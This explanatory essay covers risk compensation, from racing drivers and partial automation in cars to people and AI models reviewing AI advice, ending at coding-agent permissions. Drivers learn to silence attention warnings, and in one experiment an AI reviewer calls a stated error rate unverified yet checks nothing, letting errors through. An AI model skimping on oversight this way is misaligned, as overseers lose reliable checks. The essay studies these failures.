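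Suppose two evenly matched drivers compete for a prize worth 100 points. If both are cautious or both are aggressive, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is aggressive, that driver wins 80% of the time. Aggression adds 30 points to a driver's expected prize whatever the other driver does, so it is worthwhile whenever it raises the expected loss from crashing by less than 30 points.

Before a safety improvement, driving aggressively carries a crash cost of 40, and both drivers are cautious. Afterwards the cost is 20, and both are aggressive. Each still wins half the time but now bears the crash cost of 20, so both are worse off in the safer car. A driver on an ordinary road who gains only 10 points from going faster would stay cautious and keep the whole benefit of the improvement. Formal models of competing AI developers use similar reasoning.

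There is good evidence that rivalry makes racing drivers take more risks. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, modelled the chance that a NASCAR driver would crash in a given race between 1990 and 2003. Drivers crashed more often when rivals just below them in the championship threatened to overtake them. Rivals just above them had a weaker effect. This difference suggests that drivers were taking more risks, and not just colliding because closely ranked drivers are equally fast and often race side by side.

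*How Good Is Competition?* (Greve, 2018) describes a similar finding in Formula One by Piezunka and colleagues. Drivers with similar records collided more often, especially if they were also close in age or were near the top of the championship late in the season. *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems* (Becker and Huselid, 1992) reports that the gap between top prizes and the rest affected drivers' safety as well as their performance.

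These three studies compare how drivers behave under more and less competition. None tests whether rivals respond more strongly to a safety improvement, as a larger offset would require. A direct test would check whether accidents rose most among closely ranked drivers after they began wearing head-and-neck restraints. Bothner and colleagues' data include seasons before and after that change.

The NASCAR estimates also show that intense rivalry doesn't always produce a large offset. A restraint makes a crash less likely to injure the driver, but the driver still loses the race, and the team still has to repair the car. In the example above, both drivers would have stayed cautious if these consequences had kept the loss from a crash above 30.

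### From drivers to competing firms

Companies that use AI can face similar pressure. Suppose two payment processors compete for the same customers, and their AI systems become more reliable. If one lets its system approve larger payments with fewer human checks, it can charge less. The other may have to follow even if it would rather keep the added safety.

A firm may have less reason than a driver to limit its risks, because customers can bear much of the cost of its mistakes. But a payments company can win business by being careful, whereas a race has only one winner. If customers can see which company makes fewer errors, competition could reduce the offset instead of raising it. However, customers and competitors may never learn how often a company's AI makes costly mistakes, though racing crashes are public.

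Rivalry inside a firm may be a closer match to motor racing, because the racing studies measured individuals. Greve compares late-season Formula One to working for a company that rewards employees for outperforming each other. A manager might hand more decisions to an AI system to win a promotion over colleagues, even if the company would prefer more caution.

Race organisers can impose the same limits on every competitor so that cautious drivers are not at a disadvantage, but competitors may still find other ways to regain the lost speed. Medical Xpress' *Safety measures for Grand Prix racing drivers haven't worked* (2007) described an analysis which concluded that smaller engines and grooved tyres had not reduced speeds as intended. Similarly, if a regulator limited the size of payments AI could approve, companies might split large payments into smaller ones.

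## Cars that partly drive themselves

Partial automation takes over some of the driving, whereas a seat belt only reduces injuries in a crash. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows to keep a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). The system can't recognise every hazard, so the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any time.

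The driver's job is then much like that of a clerk who reviews an AI system's payments. A hazard leads to a crash only if both the car and the driver fail to deal with it:

chance of a crash = chance the car misses the hazard × chance the driver misses it too

Better software helps the car detect more hazards, but drivers who look away are more likely to miss them. Driver assistance also makes looking away less dangerous. In an ordinary car, someone who reads a text message for five seconds may drift out of the lane, but lane centring keeps the car on course. Drivers therefore have a reason to pay less attention, even if they never think of it as taking a risk.

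### A month in a Volvo

The most detailed evidence on attention comes from two month-long studies by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Both appeared in 2024, and the cars were already several years old.

In one study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) gave 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo to use as their own for four weeks. Cameras recorded how much of their time on motorways the drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming themselves or handling objects. The researchers compared ordinary driving with driving on Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups.

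| Time spent on distracting activities | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours on Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 drivers | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| Next 10 drivers | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| Last 9 drivers | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

Over the whole study, drivers were doing something distracting about 29% of the time when using Pilot Assist and 15% of the time when driving manually. The 29% figure mostly reflects the last nine drivers, who did more than four-fifths of the driving on Pilot Assist.

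The first 20 drivers began cautiously, spending less time on distractions with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight this had reversed. Reagan and colleagues think this was because the drivers had come to trust the system. There is little data, though. The middle group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so their 24.7% is roughly nine minutes of distraction among ten people. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported a similar change, but it covers the same first ten drivers, so it adds little independent support.

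The last nine drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Their training had stressed the system's benefits, whereas earlier training had stressed its limits, and this might have made them trust it sooner. But the researchers had also recruited them under different rules, they drove far more on motorways, and their cars had newer software, so the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

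Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Some may have done so because the road was quiet or because they wanted to eat, and might have eaten without it. If so, the gap between 15% and 29% overstates how much the system changed their behaviour.

A calculation shows how much such a change could matter. Suppose an attentive driver misses 1% of hazards and a distracted one misses 10%. A driver who is distracted 15% of the time misses 2.35% of hazards. If the car handles half of all hazards itself and the driver is no more distracted than before, the share that leads to a crash should fall to about 1.2%. If the driver is instead distracted 29% of the time, the share falls only to 1.8%, so the added distraction cancels 54% of the expected reduction.

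If the car dealt with 90% of hazards, the same increase in distraction would offset only 6% of the gain. Inattention does less harm in a more reliable car, as long as attention doesn't collapse and the hazards the car misses are no harder for the driver to handle than other hazards. But a stopped vehicle on a dark motorway may be hard for both the car and the driver to handle.

### Learning to satisfy the warnings

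The other study followed 14 people for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None of them had used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot system checked for attention by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no hands, a warning appeared, and the driver could clear it by nudging the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the warnings became more urgent, until the car slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

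According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers studied covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half of these appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the total is a poor measure of inattention. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with Autopilot locking the driver out. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

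Between the first week and the fourth, initial warnings per mile rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to clear the warning quickly and go back to what they were doing. In the seconds around each warning, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. Counting only escalations would therefore give the false impression that they had become more attentive.

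These figures cover only the time around warnings, so they don't measure how much attention changed over the whole drive. They show that a check can become easier to pass without people becoming more careful. A company that measured checking effort by counting how often staff clicked "approve" could likewise mistake more clicks for more careful checking.

### Setting the cruise control above the limit

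Drivers can also offset added safety by driving faster. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) describes a study of 40 Boston drivers who, for about four weeks, drove either a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo that also had lane centring. *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering* reports that the probability of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% when lane centring was also in use. Speeding drivers exceeded the limit by an average of 6.1 mph in manual driving and about 7 mph with either system.

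Speeding is better evidence of risk compensation than lost attention, because a driver has to choose the speed. But part of the difference could be mechanical. A person who aims for 3 mph over the limit will sometimes drift below it, while cruise control holds the speed steady. Both cars also had buttons that changed the speed in steps of 5 mph, which could lead drivers to overshoot.

IIHS used a standard formula, not a study of actual crashes, to estimate that driving 1 mph faster raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The estimate leaves out the benefits of adaptive cruise control, which usually keeps a longer distance from the car ahead than human drivers do. How much of the safety gain the extra speed offsets depends heavily on the size of those benefits. If the system would otherwise cut fatal crashes by 20%, a 10% increase in risk would offset 40% of the gain. If it would cut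 them by only 5%, the same increase would offset 190% of the gain, and drivers would be less safe than without the system.

The Oslo taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed other cars more closely but did not drive faster. Adaptive cruise control maintains the following distance automatically, so drivers who use it have less opportunity to compensate by following more closely.

### What the crash records show

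Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crashes per mile in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, those with automatic emergency braking and its warning system had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than those without. Cars that also had partial automation had a further 26% fewer (95% confidence interval 0 to 45%).

Cicchino then looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use partial automation. Cars equipped with it still had 43% fewer rear-end crashes there than cars with emergency braking alone. Since the system would rarely have been on, the cars or their owners probably differed in some other way. Cars with partial automation also had fewer crashes in which a car left its lane, by 25% on motorways and 31% on the slow roads. The motorway difference was largest in the dark, which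 suggests that better headlights explain some of it. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer of these crashes on motorways than BMWs with only lane-departure prevention, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more.

Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This does not show that drivers offset its whole benefit, because nobody knows how large the benefit would have been if their behaviour had not changed. The records also showed only which cars had the system, not whether it was on. In an earlier trial that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's system for 8 to 20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. If a system prevented half of rear-end crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their miles, rear-end crashes would fall by only 10% overall. A change of that size could easily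 go undetected in the Nissan data.

Automatic emergency braking has a much better record than partial automation. It acts only when a collision is close, and IIHS (2024) points out that most drivers leave such features switched on all the time. Drivers rarely feel it working, so they have little experience that could make them bolder. Partial automation works constantly, and each uneventful trip gives the driver another reason to trust it.

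This fits the idea that people compensate most for safety measures they notice. But emergency braking, like stability control, works without the driver's help, while partial automation requires the driver to supervise it continuously. The Nissans with partial automation also already had emergency braking, so there were fewer crashes left to prevent.

### Two fatal crashes in Fords

In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, published *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a detailed account of two crashes in early 2024. Ford drivers using BlueCruise, a system that lets people take their hands off the wheel, hit stationary cars at night at over 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor their cars braked. The crashes killed the drivers of three stationary cars, while the Ford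 drivers had minor injuries. Peltzman thought safer cars would shift danger onto pedestrians, but in these crashes it fell on people in other cars.

In the San Antonio crash, a camera was tracking the Ford driver's eyes. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of one second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Each glance reset the timer for the next warning. European safety tests require a system to detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met this standard should have warned him. But he had already received two warnings in that time, and a third might not have helped.

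The Philadelphia driver was impaired and probably using a phone while driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Ford's camera system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB named overreliance on automation as one factor, but an impaired, speeding driver might have crashed in an ordinary car too.

In both crashes, the driver just ahead had swerved around the stationary cars moments earlier, so an attentive person had at least some chance of avoiding them. These two crashes were chosen for investigation because people died, so they can show how supervision fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

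Regulators can't calculate a reliable crash rate from companies' reports either. The NTSB found that Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of all such reports. Companies with fewer reports may just be missing more crashes. Teslas automatically send the company data that reveal many crashes, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened.

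### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles junctions and city streets, but the driver remains legally responsible. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* described much heavier use than in the Volvo trials. Heavier use should make the system's effect on crashes easier to detect.

Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports a large claimed safety benefit, but any such claim depends on comparing similar driving. Interstates carried 26% of American traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, according to Cicchino, so the crash rate per mile was about three times as high on other roads. A system used only on interstates would look much safer than average even if it prevented no crashes. Full Self-Driving also works on city streets,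 which should reduce this bias, but a fair comparison would still have to match the roads, the cars and the kinds of crash counted. It would also measure the car and its supervising driver together, so a good record with attentive drivers would not show that the car was safe with inattentive ones.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Xinhua said the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries (*美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, reposted by 天天值得买, 2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla went through a red light and hit another vehicle. The reports show errors by the car that drivers failed to correct, but not the errors that drivers caught.

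Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) identified further deaths from heavily redacted federal records. A report that a system was on does not show that it caused the crash. Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (July 2026) described a case in which the driver had taken control.

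None of this reporting measures whether drivers pay less attention as the software improves. That would require following the same people through several versions of the system, or randomly assigning versions to drivers. The Volvo study came closest, because one update kept the steering active in more places, but the groups differed in too many other ways.

### Compensation, boredom or misleading names

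Drivers may watch the road less because the car seems safer, because watching is dull, or because they think the car can do more than it can. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and the evidence only partly distinguishes among them.

The NTSB distinguishes mind-wandering, which is unintentional, from deliberate misuse such as texting, and cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation for long periods. But the Volvo study recorded deliberate acts such as eating and using a phone. Drivers did these things more with Pilot Assist than when driving manually on the same dull motorways, which boredom alone can't explain. Drivers may want to do something else because they are bored, and lane centring may make it seem safe.

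A study by McDonnell and colleagues, described by Reagan and colleagues, complicates the boredom explanation. After six weeks' experience with partial automation, drivers showed a higher mental workload with the system on than when driving manually. Supervising a car may tire some people and bore others, depending on the road and on how much they trust the car.

Product names could also encourage false confidence. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla had switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept the old name in the United States. This difference could help test whether the name matters. If it does, European drivers should watch the road more after the change, but American drivers' attention should not increase.

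An earlier survey suggests that names are only part of the problem. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey of about 200 regular users of each of three systems. According to CBS News, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. "Super Cruise" sounds less automated than "Autopilot", but only Super Cruise allowed long periods of hands-free driving. Using a system may affect people more than its name does, although Cadillac and Nissan buyers may also differ.

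Advertising can undermine written instructions too. In *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*, Lambert (2026) reported in September that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had shared a video of a 98-year-old who admitted not watching the road. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) points out that Tesla's fine print still requires drivers to watch the road. The video can't show how common the habit is, but it may lead other owners to think the instruction is optional.

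The design of the steering may also affect how involved drivers stay. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of a car overtaking a lorry that was touching or crossing the lane line. Owners whose cars let them steer within the lane without switching off the automation were 40 to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Most people in both groups believed their cars allowed this kind of steering, so beliefs probably don't explain the difference. The survey measured what people said they would do, and an experiment on real roads could test whether they do it.

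## Recruiters given better and worse AI advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired professional recruiters and randomly assigned each one to receive more or less accurate AI advice about job applicants. The driving studies did not randomly vary the quality of the automation.

This is early evidence. The advice came from algorithms that software engineers wrote to predict a single test score, not from language models, and HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cites the study as a working paper. Athey, Bryan and Gans explored the underlying idea slightly earlier in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which models an employer who must weigh the benefits of an AI's choices against the need to keep a human motivated to learn about each case.

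### Why better advice could lead to worse decisions

In Dell'Acqua's model, a worker decides whether to interview a candidate, who is either good or not. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and *a* measures its precision:

density of scores among good candidates = *a* × *s*^(*a* − 1)

density of scores among other candidates = *a* × (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1)

If *a* is 1, both kinds of candidate get the same spread of scores and the AI is useless. As *a* rises, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and the others' towards 0. The worker uses Bayes' rule to combine the score with the odds before seeing it:

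odds that the candidate is good = prior odds × (*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*a* − 1)

The worker can then follow the AI or make an effort, which always reveals the right answer but lowers the worker's payoff by *C*. A correct decision adds 1 to the payoff, so effort is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is wrong about this candidate exceeds *C*. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates for whom that is true, so the worker makes less effort.

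Better AI therefore removes some mistakes from the cases the worker was already leaving unchecked, but adds some in the cases the worker now stops checking. Joint decisions get worse when it adds more mistakes than it removes.

If half of the candidates are good, the joint error rate is *t*^*a*, where *t* is the score below which the worker rejects a candidate without checking:

*t* = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *C*) ÷ *C*)^(1 ÷ (*a* − 1)))

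The AI's own error rate is 0.5^*a*. The table shows the results when *C* is 0.1.

| AI's accuracy alone | Cases the worker checks | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% increases joint errors by more than half, but further improvement lowers them again. This result depends heavily on the assumption that human effort always reveals the right answer. Dell'Acqua expects the same tension if effort only improves accuracy, but a very good AI would then lead to better joint decisions than a useless one.

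If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a check as a loss of 0.1, the worker's total loss per 100 candidates in this model falls from 9.0 to 6.5 when the AI's accuracy improves from 75% to 85%, so the worker is not being careless. An employer that pays for the checks also gains, unless its loss from each mistake is more than about five times the worker's.

### What the recruiters did

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from an online freelance platform, each with at least a year's experience. They charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew each applicant's actual ability.

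He randomly assigned the recruiters to no AI or to an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them which accuracy to expect. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus the estimated effect of that AI.

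| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed the advice more often. The difference in how often recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application was not statistically significant.

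The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). When Dell'Acqua took into account how confident recruiters said they were in each decision, the difference was on the border of significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. But the 85% group was slightly more accurate than the group without AI.

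The timings also fit the model only partly. The model predicts that recruiters with no AI would make the most effort, but they spent 10 seconds less per application than those with the 75% AI, and only slightly more than those with the 85% AI. It may take time to decide what to do about advice you disagree with. If so, the 85% group may have been quick because they had fewer disagreements to resolve, not because they stopped paying attention.

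The 75% group's extra time also shrank, from 12.5 seconds over the first 16 scored applications to 7.8 seconds over the last 16. One hour of work can't show whether the remaining extra time would have disappeared after a month.

Collins points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Dell'Acqua told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". Either the numbers or the words could have changed how people worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to. The two algorithms may also have made different kinds of mistakes, and a worse algorithm's mistakes may be easier to spot.

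### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins mainly objects that the employer should have removed the recruiters. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time, so in Collins's view they were checking its advice too much.

The experiment's figures support him. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate overrode it on about 26 of every 100 applications and ended up with 74.4 correct decisions. They must therefore have corrected 7 or 8 of its 15 mistakes and replaced 18 or 19 of its correct answers with wrong ones. Even recruiters whose AI was right more than 99% of the time overrode it on 15% of applications, although this cost them part of their bonus.

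By the same arithmetic, recruiters given the 75% AI would have had to correct about 95% of its mistakes while rejecting nearly a third of its correct advice, which is strange. The reported rate of agreement with the AI is 53%. Someone who never saw the advice and was right 72% of the time would have agreed with it on about 61% of applications, if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Perhaps the AI was less accurate on the scored applications than on the full set. Either way, the 53% is weak evidence that worse AI kept people alert.

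If everyone had followed the advice, raising the AI's accuracy by 10 points would have raised the accuracy of decisions by 10 points. Instead, the accuracy of decisions fell by one point, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −4 to +2. The recruiters therefore lost nearly all of the potential gain, but this does not measure the offset precisely, because much of the loss came from overriding good advice. People might have done that just as often if they had put in the same effort with both AIs.

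Removing the recruiters could still be a mistake. Dell'Acqua notes that applicants can tailor their CVs to get past an algorithm, and a human reviewer may notice when they do. The applicants in the experiment had no reason to tailor theirs this way.

On other tasks people do better without the AI. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) re-examines a later experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 38 minutes. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it were right 60% of the time and took 26 minutes. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth the lost accuracy only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

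### How much checking is worth paying for

Lijo also works out how long a sensible reviewer should check. Suppose a reviewer who looks for *V* minutes finds an error, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−*V* ÷ *k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find. An error that gets through costs *c* minutes of work later, and one that the reviewer catches costs *R* minutes to repair. If the AI's error rate is *q*, the best checking time is:

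*V* = *k* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

Checking isn't worth the time when the AI's error rate is below the threshold *q*₀. When the AI's error rate is above *q*₀, errors get through at the rate *q*₀, however far above it is. In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*₀ is 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer should cut checking from about 12 minutes to 4, and 0.85% of the work will still contain an error. The offset is 100%, but the reviewer has done nothing wrong, because the whole improvement has gone into saving time.

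This argument assumes that the reviewer cares about all the harm an error causes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows what can happen when the employer has more to lose than the worker. Suppose a worker who is poor at spotting AI mistakes gets a task right 75% of the time without help, using 2 units of effort. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer.

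If the AI is right 55% of the time, the worker would lose 14 × 0.20 = 2.8 units of expected success by handing over the task and save only 2 units of effort, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 65%, the expected loss is only 1.4 units, and the worker hands the task over. Accuracy falls from 75% to 65% because the AI got better. The employer loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 units and gains back only 0.6, since Huang and colleagues count only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to the employer.

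An employer can try to close this gap by paying bonuses for correct decisions, but Bastani and Cachon concluded that this becomes expensive when the AI is good. If checking catches every error and takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, the bonus for a correct decision has to be at least $4 when the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and at least $100 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

### Automation bias

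People may also follow AI advice when checking it would have been worth the effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Someone who skips a check because the effort outweighs the likely benefit is not biased, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. This makes automation bias hard to measure, because most experiments count how often people follow wrong advice, which unbiased people sometimes do too.

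The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, which could be a sensible way to save effort. People with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer, which looks more like bias unless they knew something about the system.

Wrong AI advice can badly mislead experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Of every 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These radiologists could read mammograms well, so a lack of skill can't explain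 the whole fall. But Dratsch and colleagues did not compare a more reliable AI with a less reliable one, so their figures don't show that reliability caused the deference.

The problem is much smaller in some other settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) classed 9.0% of responses from the American public and 3.9% of those from West Point cadets as automation bias. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice but no more willing to follow correct advice.

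### Fact-checkers who could see how sure the AI was

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI predictions reduce human effort. The researchers paid people to judge whether statements were true and let them use any outside sources. An AI based on GPT-4o gave the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often statements were true, so about 70% of statements rated 0.7, for example, were true.

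Their method depends on one curve, *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of *x*. They call it a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, it is all a designer needs to know about how people respond. Someone who just follows the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A person should decide when *V*(*x*) is higher than that, and the AI should decide when it is lower. The shape of the curve also tests Dell'Acqua's idea. If it bends upwards throughout, more precise predictions always help people on average. If people's effort falls sharply as the AI becomes more certain, part of the curve can bend downwards, and vaguer predictions may then work better.

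Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. People made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50–50. But the curve bent upwards, so precise advice still helped. People did better than the AI only when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow it.

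A second experiment compared ways of sharing the work. On average, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the time people spent per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share who used outside sources from 69% to 63%. Yet accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate, except on statements the AI rated as probably false. People lost more accuracy through overconfidence in their own findings.

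The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its probabilities. This arrangement was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Hiding the probabilities from people made almost no difference (74.7%), so the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, not from having them work together on the same case.

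The 2026 update predicts results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model that was right 86.4% of the time by itself with access to the web. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 74.1% for GPT-4o on the same sample of statements. Better AI would therefore improve joint decisions considerably, although about a third of the AI's own gain in accuracy would be lost. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements to judge, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Nobody in the experiment used the new model, so these predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability from it as they did to the same probability from the old one.

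In both Dell'Acqua's experiment and this one, people made less effort when they had better advice, but only Dell'Acqua found signs that this left them worse off. The fact-checkers were amateurs and could see how sure the AI was about each statement, which helped them decide where to make an effort. The fact-checking result is better supported, because Agarwal and colleagues had far more data and used their first experiment to predict the results of the second.

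### Language models as reviewers

Lijo tested a similar idea with a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of the human reviewer. The model reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up in company filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

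When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked less as the rate fell, but it almost always checked either all of a brief's figures or none. It checked every figure in every brief at error rates of 10% or more, and checked nothing in about three-quarters of the briefs at 2%.

Lijo then used briefs with a true error rate of 30% but stated in the prompt that the rate was 3%. The model made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and errors got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but didn't check anything.

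This experiment does not replicate Dell'Acqua's result, because the errors came from a false belief about the AI and not from better AI. The briefs with a true error rate of 2% contained no errors, so they could not show whether less checking let more errors through. The experiment does show that a second AI does not automatically check more diligently than a person, at least when its instructions penalize effort.

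### The stakes stayed the same

In all of these experiments, the consequences of a mistake stayed the same when the advice was better. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were filling the same job whichever AI they had, and the fact-checkers earned the same amount for every correct answer. The results therefore cover how much effort people put into checking AI advice, but not whether they delegate higher-stakes decisions to better AI.

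Under Lijo's formula, if the loss from an error grows tenfold, a reviewer who bears that loss should spend about 12 more minutes checking and let through only a tenth as many errors. The expected loss from errors then stays at about 5 minutes per task.

People seem to be more careful with AI when more is at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers. When they were given the advice whether or not they wanted it, money made them more accurate because they overrode the advice more often. In the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described checking AI less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry and when it had repeatedly done well. One person became more careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

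But the researchers chose the stakes in those experiments. An experiment could test the other response by giving some firms a better AI and letting every firm decide whether to use its AI for junior or senior appointments, and how many of the AI's choices to review. Records of the permissions that people give coding agents over time come closer to such a test, because users set those limits.

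## Coding agents and the permissions their users grant

A coding agent is an AI system that uses a computer to write software. To fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands to test the result and tries again if the tests fail. Two kinds of settings limit what it can do. According to OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, a sandbox controls what the agent can technically reach, such as which folders it can change and whether it can use the internet, and an approval policy controls when it must stop and ask the user.

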